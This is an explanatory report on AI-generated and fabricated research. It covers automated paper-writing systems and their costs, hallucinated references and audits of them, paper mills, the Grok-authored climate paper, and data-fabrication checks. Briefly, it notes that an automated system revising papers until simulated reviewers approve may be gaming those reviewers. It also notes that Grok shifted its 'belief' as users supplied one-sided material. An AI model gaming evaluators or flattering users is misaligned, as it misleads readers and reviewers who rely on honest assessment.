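In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system of the same name that aims to improve on published work. It looks for weaknesses in the best existing method and tests its own ideas on a small part of the data before running the full experiment. It then removes parts of the new method to see which produce the gain, and answers simulated reviewers with further experiments. Starting from 107 papers accepted at leading conferences, it beat the human method in 86 cases, with an average improvement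 of 25.2%. Some of that gain may be luck, because the system keeps whichever idea performs best, but other people can check by running the code.

The evidence on the quality of the papers is weaker, because it comes from automated reviewers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, scored ScientistTwo's papers higher than the average paper accepted at two leading conferences. Vats and colleagues used the same tool and found that it matched ICLR's real decisions 71% of the time. A system that revises its papers until a simulated reviewer approves them may also be tailoring them to score well with automated reviewers, whether or not people would rate them as highly.

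### What a paper costs

Kong and colleagues put the cost of the first version of The AI Scientist, from 2024, at about $15 a paper. In September 2026, AppliedScientist's five rounds of revision cost about $65 and took nine hours on one graphics processor. The $65 covered far more experiments and reviewing, so the difference isn't evidence that prices are rising. But the $65 excludes the money already spent on the original research.

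Other systems write papers continuously. In their survey, Kong and colleagues describe one called FARS, which ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers using 11.4 billion tokens. That averages one paper every 2.3 hours, with 114 million tokens per paper. At an average price of $1 per million tokens, each paper would cost $114, but this is a rough estimate because token prices vary widely between models.

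The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, an average of $200 each. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, objects that OpenAI did not report which other problems it tried and failed to solve. Failed attempts would raise the cost per solution. If OpenAI had tried 100 problems at $200 each and solved ten, each solution would have cost $2,000, which is still very little for a problem that had defeated mathematicians for years.

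| Date | Output | Cost of running the models | Left out of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A machine-learning paper by the first AI Scientist | about $15 | People's time to select and check papers |
| Second half of 2026 | The solution to an open mathematics problem | about $200 on average | Failed attempts, writing and formal checking |
| September 2026 | Five rounds of revision with new experiments by AppliedScientist | about $65 | The original research, code and manuscript |

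To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a researcher who costs an employer $90,000 a year spends four months on a computational paper. The paper costs $30,000, which is 2,000 times The AI Scientist's $15 and about 460 times AppliedScientist's $65. A clinical trial costs far more. Even the median asking price for first authorship from a paper mill, $788, is about twelve times AppliedScientist's $65.

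An honest user also has to check the paper, which is a large expense. If the same researcher spends two working days on it, the check costs about $800, many times more than generating the paper. Somebody who doesn't care whether the results are right can skip the check and save nearly the whole cost. Automation therefore makes producing papers much cheaper for everyone, but especially for people who are careless or dishonest.

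### Cheap and correct

A result from November 2026 shows that readers can no longer safely ignore a paper just because it cost nothing to make, as they could when SCIgen was the cheapest way to make one. If a company wants to connect a set of towns with power lines, and every possible line has a price, the cheapest set of lines that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. For decades, computer scientists looked for a method that finds this tree in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices. The best such method came extremely close, and a method that did use random choices had already succeeded.

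*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solved the famous problem named in its title. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", by OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, with minimal intellectual intervention from people. They verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent roughly two years on the same problem. Anyone who judged the paper by the human effort behind its ideas would have dismissed a correct answer.

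A second paper from the same month, *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), shows a similar division of labour. It concerns spanning tree congestion, the problem of choosing a tree so that no single link carries too much of a network's traffic. According to its disclosure, Claude Opus 5.5 discovered the initial algorithm and a result about how hard the problem is. The human authors simplified both, wrote the manuscript and checked the results.

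Bad writing doesn't show that a paper is wrong, either. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. He also reports that Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without an AI's help, and its citations often irrelevant. An editor who judged it by presentation would probably have rejected it.

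A long and expensive paper can also fail to support its claim. On 25 November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page paper, written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra, that proposes a quantum theory of gravity. IO+ reports that it used about 400 million tokens, three and a half times as many as the average FARS paper. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, calls it the work of a serious physicist but says that it doesn't come close to establishing such a theory. He argues that it sidesteps some of the long-standing problems with its approach and assumes away or ignores the rest. Oppenheim is a physicist who favours a different approach, so others may judge the paper less harshly. They will still have to read the argument, because the page count and computing bill don't show whether it is correct.

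## Fabricated papers in Google Scholar, preprint servers and journals

Fabricated papers can mislead people only if they appear where people look for research. Some of the evidence that chatbot-written papers appear there comes from chatbot text left in by authors who apparently had not read their own manuscripts. Early versions of ChatGPT often warned users that the information it gave might be out of date, and some authors pasted the warning into a paper along with the rest of the answer. Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, searched for two such phrases, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data".

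### The 139 papers

The search returned 227 papers, which the four researchers read and sorted together. They set aside 88 that declared their use of a chatbot or had a legitimate reason to use one. They judged that the remaining 139 used one deceptively or without declaring it.

| Subject | Non-indexed journals | Indexed journals | Student papers in university databases | Working papers, mostly preprints | All venues |
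|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 13 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Environment | 18 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Computing | 18 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 |
| Other | 40 | 7 | 11 | 2 | 60 |
| All subjects | 89 | 19 | 19 | 12 | 139 |

Haider and colleagues call all 139 papers "GPT-fabricated", but a leftover phrase only shows that a chatbot wrote some of the text. A hospital team with 60 real patients could have left one in by accident. The researchers found the phrases in most parts of the papers, including the methods, where they are more worrying because authors who ran a study shouldn't need a chatbot to supply the details of what they did.

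The researchers stress that 57% of the papers concern health, the environment or computing, which they regard as policy-relevant and open to influence campaigns. Computing is the largest of the three groups and the least obviously political. Without it, the share is 34%. The researchers don't compare these shares with the mix of subjects in Google Scholar as a whole, so the figures can't show that chatbot users favour controversial topics.

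The team searched Google for copies of each paper by its exact title and checked the results by hand. The 20 health papers were at 46 web addresses on 20 different sites, and the 27 environmental papers were at 56 addresses on 26 sites. The most common host was ResearchGate, a social network where researchers upload their work. These counts are probably too low, because the search missed copies with altered titles and the team did not check pirate libraries or Wikipedia.

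Haider and colleagues worry about "evidence hacking", their term for the coordinated and malicious manipulation of the evidence that a society relies on. A campaign against a vaccine, for instance, could generate 50 studies of its side effects and post them where Google Scholar would collect them. The study shows that such papers can get in and spread, but not that anyone coordinated these 139, and many of their authors may have wanted only a publication or a grade. Researchers have also tested how easily false research gets through, using papers about bixonimania, a disease they invented.

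### Why the sample can't show how common such papers are

A paper could enter the sample only if a chatbot produced one of two particular phrases, nobody deleted it, and Google Scholar had indexed the text. Nobody knows how often this happens. The 139 papers represent about 14,000 if one in 100 undeclared chatbot-written papers still contains such a phrase, and about 1.4 million if only one in 10,000 does.

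The same problem affects the breakdown by venue. If a copy editor deletes the phrase, the paper drops out of the sample even though it is no more genuine, so journals that edit carefully will appear to have fewer of these papers than they do. Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Newer chatbots can search the web, which reduces the need for disclaimers about outdated information, so the number of leftover phrases could fall while undeclared use rises.

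Longer lists also include only the cases that somebody noticed and recorded. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that a database started in March 2024 held 1,054 examples of suspected undeclared AI use by May 2026. The article credits the database to Guillaume Cabanac, who built the Problematic Paper Screener, although the description also fits Academ-AI, another public list.

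Undeclared AI use is also far too common to be a good sign of fabrication. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) covers a Peking University study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. Only 76 disclosed the use of AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had rules on such use. Of the papers that the researchers suspected of using these tools, about one in 40 disclosed it. Many of the rest presumably report real research by people who feared that reviewers would think less of them.

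### Papers that share a source

A different approach is to look for papers that have too much in common. James Heathers, who investigates errors in medical research, found the same few odd mistakes in about 200 papers on Google Scholar. According to Rock-Torcivia, one was "Kolmogorovor information complexity", which garbles the name of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. Another was "after adjusted by common confounding factors". Several papers also mentioned "5 mL gel-containing biochemistry tubes", which is not the usual term.

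Independent authors seldom make the same mistakes. If one author in 1,000 makes each of two such errors, and the errors occur independently, only one in a million will make both. Researchers copy standard descriptions of methods from one another, so the tubes alone would be weak evidence. Heathers suspects that the papers are variants of a single paper that a mill sold many times. All of them concern patient data, so doctors could act on them.

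This is better evidence of fabrication than a leftover chatbot phrase. A reader could easily mistake one paper mill's output for the work of 200 teams. The evidence that AI was involved is weaker, because language models rarely misspell a famous name. The mill may have started from a badly written template and used a model, if at all, to vary the rest.

An affiliation can also reveal a common source. Retraction Watch described an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers that each had at least one co-author who listed the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network as an affiliation. Guidelines and patents often cited these papers.

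Scancar and colleagues extended this idea to a whole field, cancer research, with a classifier that flags papers worded like retracted paper-mill papers. It flagged 261,245 of 2.6 million papers, or 9.87%, Business Standard reports. By 2022 the flagged share exceeded 10% even in top cancer journals. The researchers know how many papers they examined, so they can calculate the share flagged, which a search for leftover phrases does not allow. A flag does not prove fraud, but the classifier flagged about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, which suggests few false alarms on the prose of that period.

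The flagged share of cancer papers peaked in 2022, according to SciTechDaily's *Fake Research Is Flooding Cancer Science, Study Warns*, although the data run to 2024. Mills may have sold fewer cancer papers after 2022, or they may have switched to language models, but the totals alone don't show which. The classifier could miss papers written by language models because their wording would look less like the older papers it was trained on.

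### Names on work that people never did

An author's name is also weak evidence of who did the research. Customers of paper mills pay to have their names on work they didn't do, and other researchers are credited with invented work without knowing it. Maxim Topaz of the Columbia School of Nursing told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that AI tools sometimes cite a real author for research the tools made up. This happened to Cabanac, who, according to a feature in *Nature* (2026), came across a reference to a nonexistent *Nature* paper under his name. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

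Those are hallucinated references, each only a line long. Putting a real researcher's name on an entire paper would take little more effort. Google Scholar takes the names from the file without checking with the people named that they wrote it.

### The climate paper with a chatbot as first author

*A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Cohler, Legates and colleagues, 2025), published on 21 March 2025, disputes human-caused global warming and lists Grok 3, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as its first author. Its human authors include the astrophysicist Willie Soon, who had received more than a million dollars from the fossil fuel industry over the years, according to an AFP report in the Bangkok Post, *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial*.

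The paper argues that human emissions are only about 4% of the carbon entering the atmosphere each year, that climate models fit the data badly, and that the Sun could explain half or more of the warming. It makes two errors that a competent reviewer should have caught. First, the 4% argument fails on the paper's own figures. People add about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, while the oceans take up about 5 billion and the land about 3 billion. If nature removes more carbon than it releases, it can't be the source of the increase. Second, the paper states that fossil fuels have fallen from 80% to 60% of the world's energy mix since 2000, but their share is still around 80%.

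The journal, *Science of Climate Change*, belongs to the Norwegian Climate Realists. The journal's aim is to publish work that contradicts the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* found no listing for the journal in the Web of Science or two other databases.

The journal's editors accepted the paper 12 days after submission. A median of 25 days had been short enough to make Cabanac and colleagues suspicious of a computing journal. The journal that accepted this paper promises at least two reviewers, but the paper's acknowledgements list "a reviewer and the editor-in-chief". The editor-in-chief was the physicist Hermann Harde, who wrote or co-wrote nine of the paper's 47 references. Another reference is a lecture on YouTube.

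Promoters presented the paper as peer-reviewed and neutral. Science Feedback found that a blog post about it by Robert Malone, who is known for false claims about vaccines, had more than a million views. It also found that the website Slay News had said the paper confirmed that climate change was "a hoax". On Substack, Blackmon praised a "sterile analysis by AI tech", free from funders who already had conclusions in mind.

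The paper's account of its authorship undermines the claim of neutrality. According to the paper, Grok wrote the entire manuscript, but the human authors noticed that recent papers by Harde and Soon were missing. They supplied this evidence, and Grok then revised its assessment. They still describe the result as Grok's "true belief at this point in time". Chatbots often come to agree with a user who keeps supplying material on one side, so the result mainly shows what four people could get Grok to write.

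AFP interviewed several critics of the paper. Mark Neff, a professor of environmental sciences, argued that language models can't reason and so can't do research, but this argument is weaker now that models have solved open problems in mathematics. Elisabeth Bik, who tracks scientific misconduct, made an objection that holds up better. She noted that the paper lists its datasets but not the prompts, so readers can't tell what the authors asked Grok to do with the data. Ashwinee Panda, an AI safety researcher at the University of Maryland, added that anybody could say an AI wrote their paper and call it unbiased, with no evidence for either claim.

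The missing prompts also make it hard to say whether the paper counts as fabricated. It is labelled a review and mostly repeats claims from earlier work, which would make it a bad paper rather than a fabricated one. But its methods section describes calculations comparing model runs with temperature records, and it cites a 2018 paper by other people for the results. A reader can't tell whether Grok, or anyone else, ran these calculations.

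Most of this is ordinary advocacy. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, called the paper a "retread", and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, described the use of AI as a ploy to make an old, false argument seem new. A sympathetic journal would probably have published the same paper without Grok's name on it.

Grok made the work faster. xAI released the model on 17 February 2025, and the authors submitted the paper on 6 March. But Grok also made many mistakes in the references, which the human authors had to correct.

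The AI byline made the case unusual because it let promoters claim that no one with a stake in the paper's conclusions had written it. A reputable journal would have refused the paper because of that byline. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, rules out AI authors because software can't take responsibility for a paper or declare a conflict of interest.

A copy of the paper is on the Alaska Legislature's document server, where its government address could make it look official. The file doesn't show who submitted it or to which committee, but its page numbers are marked as preliminary, which suggests somebody obtained it soon after publication. The legislature posts material from the public alongside its own documents. *Exposing Alaska’s Green New Deal (Part II)* (Andrews, 2025) describes how a committee aide uploaded a letter opposing a renewable-energy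 bill after its writer complained that it was missing. The climate paper may have arrived the same way, and its presence on the server is not evidence that the legislature requested or endorsed it.

### Why removal is slow and incomplete

A journal founded to contradict the IPCC has little reason to retract a paper for doing so. Ordinary journals are also slow to correct or retract papers. The Conversation's *Bogus scientific papers are enriching fraudsters and slowing lifesaving medical research* reports that 97% of 712 problematic genetics papers remained uncorrected after researchers had identified them. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the papers that a recent biomedical audit found to contain fabricated references, though some of those papers were only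 weeks old.

Part of the delay comes from the need to be fair. Rock-Torcivia explains that when *Science* suspects undisclosed AI use, it notifies the authors' institution, which must then investigate. An editor who skipped this step could wrongly accuse someone of fraud. An editor may also be certain that a paper broke disclosure rules without having proof that its patients were invented.

A journal that retracts a paper usually leaves it online with a notice attached, but it can't attach that notice to copies on ResearchGate, in a university archive or on a legislature's server. Deleting the original can make matters worse, because a reader who finds a copy then has no marked version to compare it with. Preprint servers such as arXiv also keep earlier versions available after an author withdraws a paper. Nobody is responsible for finding every copy, and Google Scholar can keep listing those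 that remain.

A retraction also doesn't change the documents that have already cited the paper. If a clinical guideline relied on the paper, the guideline's developers have to notice the retraction and decide whether their advice is still justified.

Haider and colleagues warn that retractions can backfire too, because movements that distrust scientific institutions may treat retractions as proof of censorship. They suggest that academic search engines let users filter results by peer review or by whether an established index covers the journal. A filter for indexed journals would have hidden 120 of the 139 papers in their sample, but also every legitimate preprint.

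## References to works that do not exist

A paper that reports real research can cite studies that don't exist. Suppose a hospital team treats 60 patients with a blood-pressure drug, asks a chatbot for earlier trials of the drug, and pastes the answer into its paper's reference list without looking the trials up. If one of the trials doesn't exist, the paper contains a hallucinated reference. This doesn't affect the patients' readings, but a reader who looks for the cited trial as earlier evidence won't find it.

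Researchers can count invented references on a larger scale than invented patients, because anyone with a good database can check whether a cited work exists.

### How a model composes a reference

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Without a search tool, it cannot look up a trial when somebody asks for one, so it writes authors, a title, a journal and a year of the kind that tend to follow such a request. If its training text contained the real reference many times, the most likely continuation is usually that reference. Otherwise, the model uses the format it has learned for references and fills it with plausible details. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) treats accurate recall and invention as two outcomes of the same process.

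Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the model's size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. By this formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in other ways, so size may not be the whole cause. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best-performing model, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing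 school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

The smallest models make crude errors. One gave nine references for political science, eight of which were the same 1971 book with different years. Another listed an author named Smith on all 24 topics. Larger models more often name a real paper and get a detail wrong, usually the authors. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, found that author names were wrong far more often than any other field across 108,000 references. They also found a small set of artificial neurons in one model that were linked to these errors, and suppressing those neurons made the model's references more accurate.

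A search tool helps because it gives the model a real record to copy. But the model still writes the reference, so it can mix the record with inaccurate details from its training or cite something that the search never returned. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that such systems hallucinated 3 to 13% of the web addresses they cited. Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, had the highest rates. When the systems could test their links and correct them, dead links fell below 1%, although a working link can still lead to the wrong paper.

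### Error rates by model

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues tested models without web search. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it in full, with a PubMed number or a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). Any real paper counted, even if it didn't support the passage.

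Of 24,518 answers, 55.4% named a paper that the team could not find in any of four databases. The rate for individual models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined 52.1% of requests, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. The combined rate for the five models released in 2026, the latest in May, was 35.3%.

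| Model | Named a real paper with a correct identifier | Authors right, among those | Right in every field, among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| All 26 models | 30.9% | 51.7% | 14.9% |

When a reference listed the wrong authors, the first author was usually right and the model had invented the rest. The test may overstate the problem in ordinary use, because many people use chatbots that can search the web. Also, 50 of the 69 passages came from published papers that had cited a fabricated reference at that point, and these passages may be unusually hard. The models hardly ever reproduced the published fabrications and made up new ones instead.

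Rates also depend heavily on what counts as invented. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 references from ten models in March 2026 and found rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With looser matching, the rates fell to between 9.3% and 23.8%, so many of the failures were probably garbled versions of real papers. Models did worse on recent work than on classics, and worse in structural engineering than in AI. Haiku 4.5 had a higher rate than its predecessor, so newer models were not always better.

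Naser also found that comparing the answers of several models is an easy way to check whether a reference is real. A title given by only one model matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, but a title given by at least three matched one 95.6% of the time. Several models can reproduce the title of the same real paper, but they are unlikely to make up the same fake one.

### Two audits of published papers

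These rates apply to chatbots' answers, which authors can check before they publish. Two teams have measured how many invented references end up in the literature. Maxim Topaz and four colleagues published the first audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software scanned 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and kept the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number. It compared the text of each reference with the PubMed record for that number. When the two didn't match, it filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases for the cited work. It counted the reference as an error if it found the work under another number, and as fabricated if it found it in none of them.

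A detection system flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one such reference. By 2025 the rate was one in 458, and for papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. A validation put the system's precision at 91%, so roughly 360 of the flagged references may be real. The researchers could not tell whether the fabricated references came from language models, paper mills or individual fraudsters.

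Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method on 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a sample of PubMed Central. They first searched for each title in two large databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works, such as news articles, and cleaned up badly extracted titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest.

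Some references fail such a search for innocent reasons, and false ones existed before ChatGPT. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a 2022 security paper that cites a conference paper missing from the conference's proceedings. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its fairly stable level before 2023, rather than labelling individual references as hallucinated. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued through December, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

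| | *Lancet* audit | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References examined | 97.1 million, all with PubMed numbers | 111 million, with or without them |
| What it counts | Individual references that no database contains | The rise in unmatched references since before 2023 |
| Main result | 4,046 from January 2023 to February 2026 | 146,932 in 2025 |
| Rate in PubMed Central, late 2025 | 51.3 per 10,000 papers | about 1,400 per 10,000 papers |

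The last row adjusts for the different sizes of the collections. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, 27 times the *Lancet* figure.

The requirement for a PubMed number probably explains much of the gap. An invented paper has no PubMed number, so the *Lancet* audit could detect it only if the reference carried another paper's number. A reader commenting below Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers' software often attached these numbers by mistake. The audit's filters may also have removed some fabricated references. According to *Practical Neurology*, the validation estimated precision but not recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system caught.

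Zhao and colleagues' estimate could instead be too high, because it includes any growth in unmatched references, whatever the cause. The excess would also rise if authors now cite more obscure reports, or if models garble more real titles beyond recognition. The team still considers its figure a lower bound. It treated a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so it would have missed any fabricated reference that had already spread. The excess is also larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts show more signs of language-model use.

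Hand-checked samples give some support to the higher estimate, at least in computing. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) examined four supercomputing conferences and found no untraceable titles in 2021 but 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. That is about 1,080 untraceable titles per 10,000 papers. Zhao and colleagues' arXiv rate is equivalent to about 1,170 if each paper has about 30 references. The two figures are this close partly by chance, since a few papers account for many of the 38 titles. For biomedicine, the *Lancet* count is best treated as a minimum, and the excess as a rough estimate of the total.

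### Who cites invented works and who gets the credit

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% had one or two. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. One would expect this if many authors accept a few suggestions from a chatbot without checking them. If a small number of forgers were generating whole papers, the invented references would be concentrated in fewer papers.

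Authors who cite nonexistent works tend to be newcomers. Zhao and colleagues found that the last authors on these papers had 62% fewer publications up to 2022 on arXiv, and 27% fewer in PubMed Central, than last authors on similar papers without such references. By 2025, they were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Small teams cited nonexistent works at higher rates than large ones, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

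Invented references tend to credit researchers who are already prominent. They name a real, identifiable researcher less often than genuine references do, but the researchers they name have 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those in comparable genuine references. They are also somewhat more likely to have male names. The genuine references in the same papers lean towards prominent researchers too, so a chatbot's suggestions may skew credit even when every work exists.

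### How they get past reviewers

Existing checks stop only a minority of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions get past the moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. Rejected manuscripts have 4.5 times the rate of hallucinated references found in accepted ones, presumably because manuscripts with careless references tend to have other faults. arXiv has since announced one-year bans for authors who submit hallucinated references. The team also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Rates of hallucinated references were lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and higher in the least influential tenth, with no clear trend in between.

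The best-known cases come from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, which sells detection software, scanned 4,841 accepted papers and reported 100 hallucinated references in 53 of them. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post, quotes the conference board as saying that reviewers were instructed that year to flag hallucinations.

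In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classed 66 of the 100 references as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details, such as a real title with the wrong authors. Four had a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper, so a reviewer who clicked the link and saw a real article might have looked no further. Others were easier to spot, including one that listed its author as "Firstname Lastname".

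Papers citing nonexistent works have also appeared at conferences other than NeurIPS. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 such papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent of the three.

An invented reference is harder to recognise once it has been published. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number that correspond to no real publication. Somebody who looks up an invented title may therefore find it. One of the NeurIPS references had appeared in an earlier preprint, whose authors later removed it. Bienz and colleagues traced a missing conference paper to an unfinished manuscript with empty figures, which somebody had uploaded to ResearchGate on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline.

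### Software that checks references

Programs can look up every reference in a manuscript, but they raise many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found 33 to be invented or otherwise faulty and 71 to be sound.

| Tool | Faulty references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
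|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tools misread PDFs, and their databases have gaps. False alarms matter even more in practice, where invented references are much rarer than in this test. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers with 50 references each, and 150 of the 50,000 references don't exist. At RefChecker's rates, the software would catch about 145 of them but also flag some 25,000 real ones, so people would have to check about 175 flags for each invented reference they found. These rates are imprecise because they come from only three documents. Better filters help a great deal, as the *Lancet* audit's 91% precision shows, but someone still has to check the flagged references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, manually checked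 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as hallucinated.

False references may be easier to prevent while a paper is being written. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* argues for changing how authors produce documents, so that false references are hard to insert and real ones are easy to verify. Topaz and colleagues similarly suggest that the database should supply the whole record, so that the model has no fields to fill in.

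### When an invented reference matters

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called the *Lancet* audit "simplistic" because it treated all references alike. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, distinguish references that provide background from those that serve as data. If the hospital team's introduction cites a nonexistent paper on how common high blood pressure is, the trial's result is unaffected. But if a review reports that 5 of 100 articles mention a side effect, and those five don't exist, the reviewers have fabricated data. Resnik and Hosseini argue that this can be misconduct even if nobody meant to deceive, because using a chatbot's references without checking them shows indifference to a known risk.

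Review articles also had the highest rate of fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit, 57% higher than other papers. In an accompanying commentary, two former editors of medical journals called for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough when a paper has one or two that are incidental to its findings. His position seems better for a trial with real patients, since retraction would remove genuine evidence along with the bad reference.

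Hosseini considers citing real papers for things they don't show a bigger problem than citing invented ones, and the evidence supports him. A meta-analysis that he and Resnik cite found inaccuracies in almost 17% of quotations in medical publications, about half of them major. If the same rates applied to references, about four in a paper with 51 would fail to support the claims they accompany. Even on Zhao and colleagues' estimate, there is only one invented reference for every seven papers. Checking that a cited work exists doesn't show whether it supports the claim.

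An invented reference is weak evidence that the research itself is fake, although it shows that nobody opened the cited work and should make a reader more suspicious of the rest. Suppose 2% of papers in a field are fabricated, and an invented reference appears in 30% of those but only 3% of genuine papers. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and a paper with an invented reference has a 17% chance of being fabricated. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

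Large numbers of false references, or repeated patterns of them, are more telling. The *Lancet* audit found a surgical review in which 18 of 30 references didn't exist, each tailored to the paper's narrow topic and credited to real urologists. It also found 11 papers in one surgical journal by the same two core authors, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. A careless author might let one false reference through, but it is hard to see how anyone who had read the literature could have compiled those lists.

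Editors can infer much less from an accurate reference list than they once could. Compiling 50 relevant references used to require at least some familiarity with a field, but a model connected to a database can now do it in minutes, even for a study that never took place. Bienz and colleagues expect fully invented references to disappear as models improve, even if authors go on publishing generated text that they haven't checked. Editors would then lose one of the few signs of carelessness that they can verify without seeing the data.

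## Synthetic datasets and invented results

Data used to be harder to fake than prose or a reference list. Someone inventing blood-pressure readings for 60 patients has to reproduce many small patterns that are never described in the paper. Heavier patients tend to have higher readings, and nurses who read a dial tend to round to the nearest ten. A few patients miss appointments, which leaves gaps in the data, and clinic visits rarely fall on a Sunday. People who make up numbers usually forget some of this, and they overuse certain digits without noticing.

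Software can detect such traces. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* (2021) added 50 fake tumour samples to 100 real ones, and machine learning told them apart with near-perfect accuracy by how often each digit appeared. The fakes came from simple methods such as drawing random numbers, so those made with better tools might be harder to detect.

### Averages that cannot exist

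One check requires only the published paper. Suppose 20 people answer a question in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the paper gives their average as 3.47. That average is impossible because the 20 answers must add up to a whole number, and a total of 69 gives an average of 3.45, while the next possible total, 70, gives 3.50.

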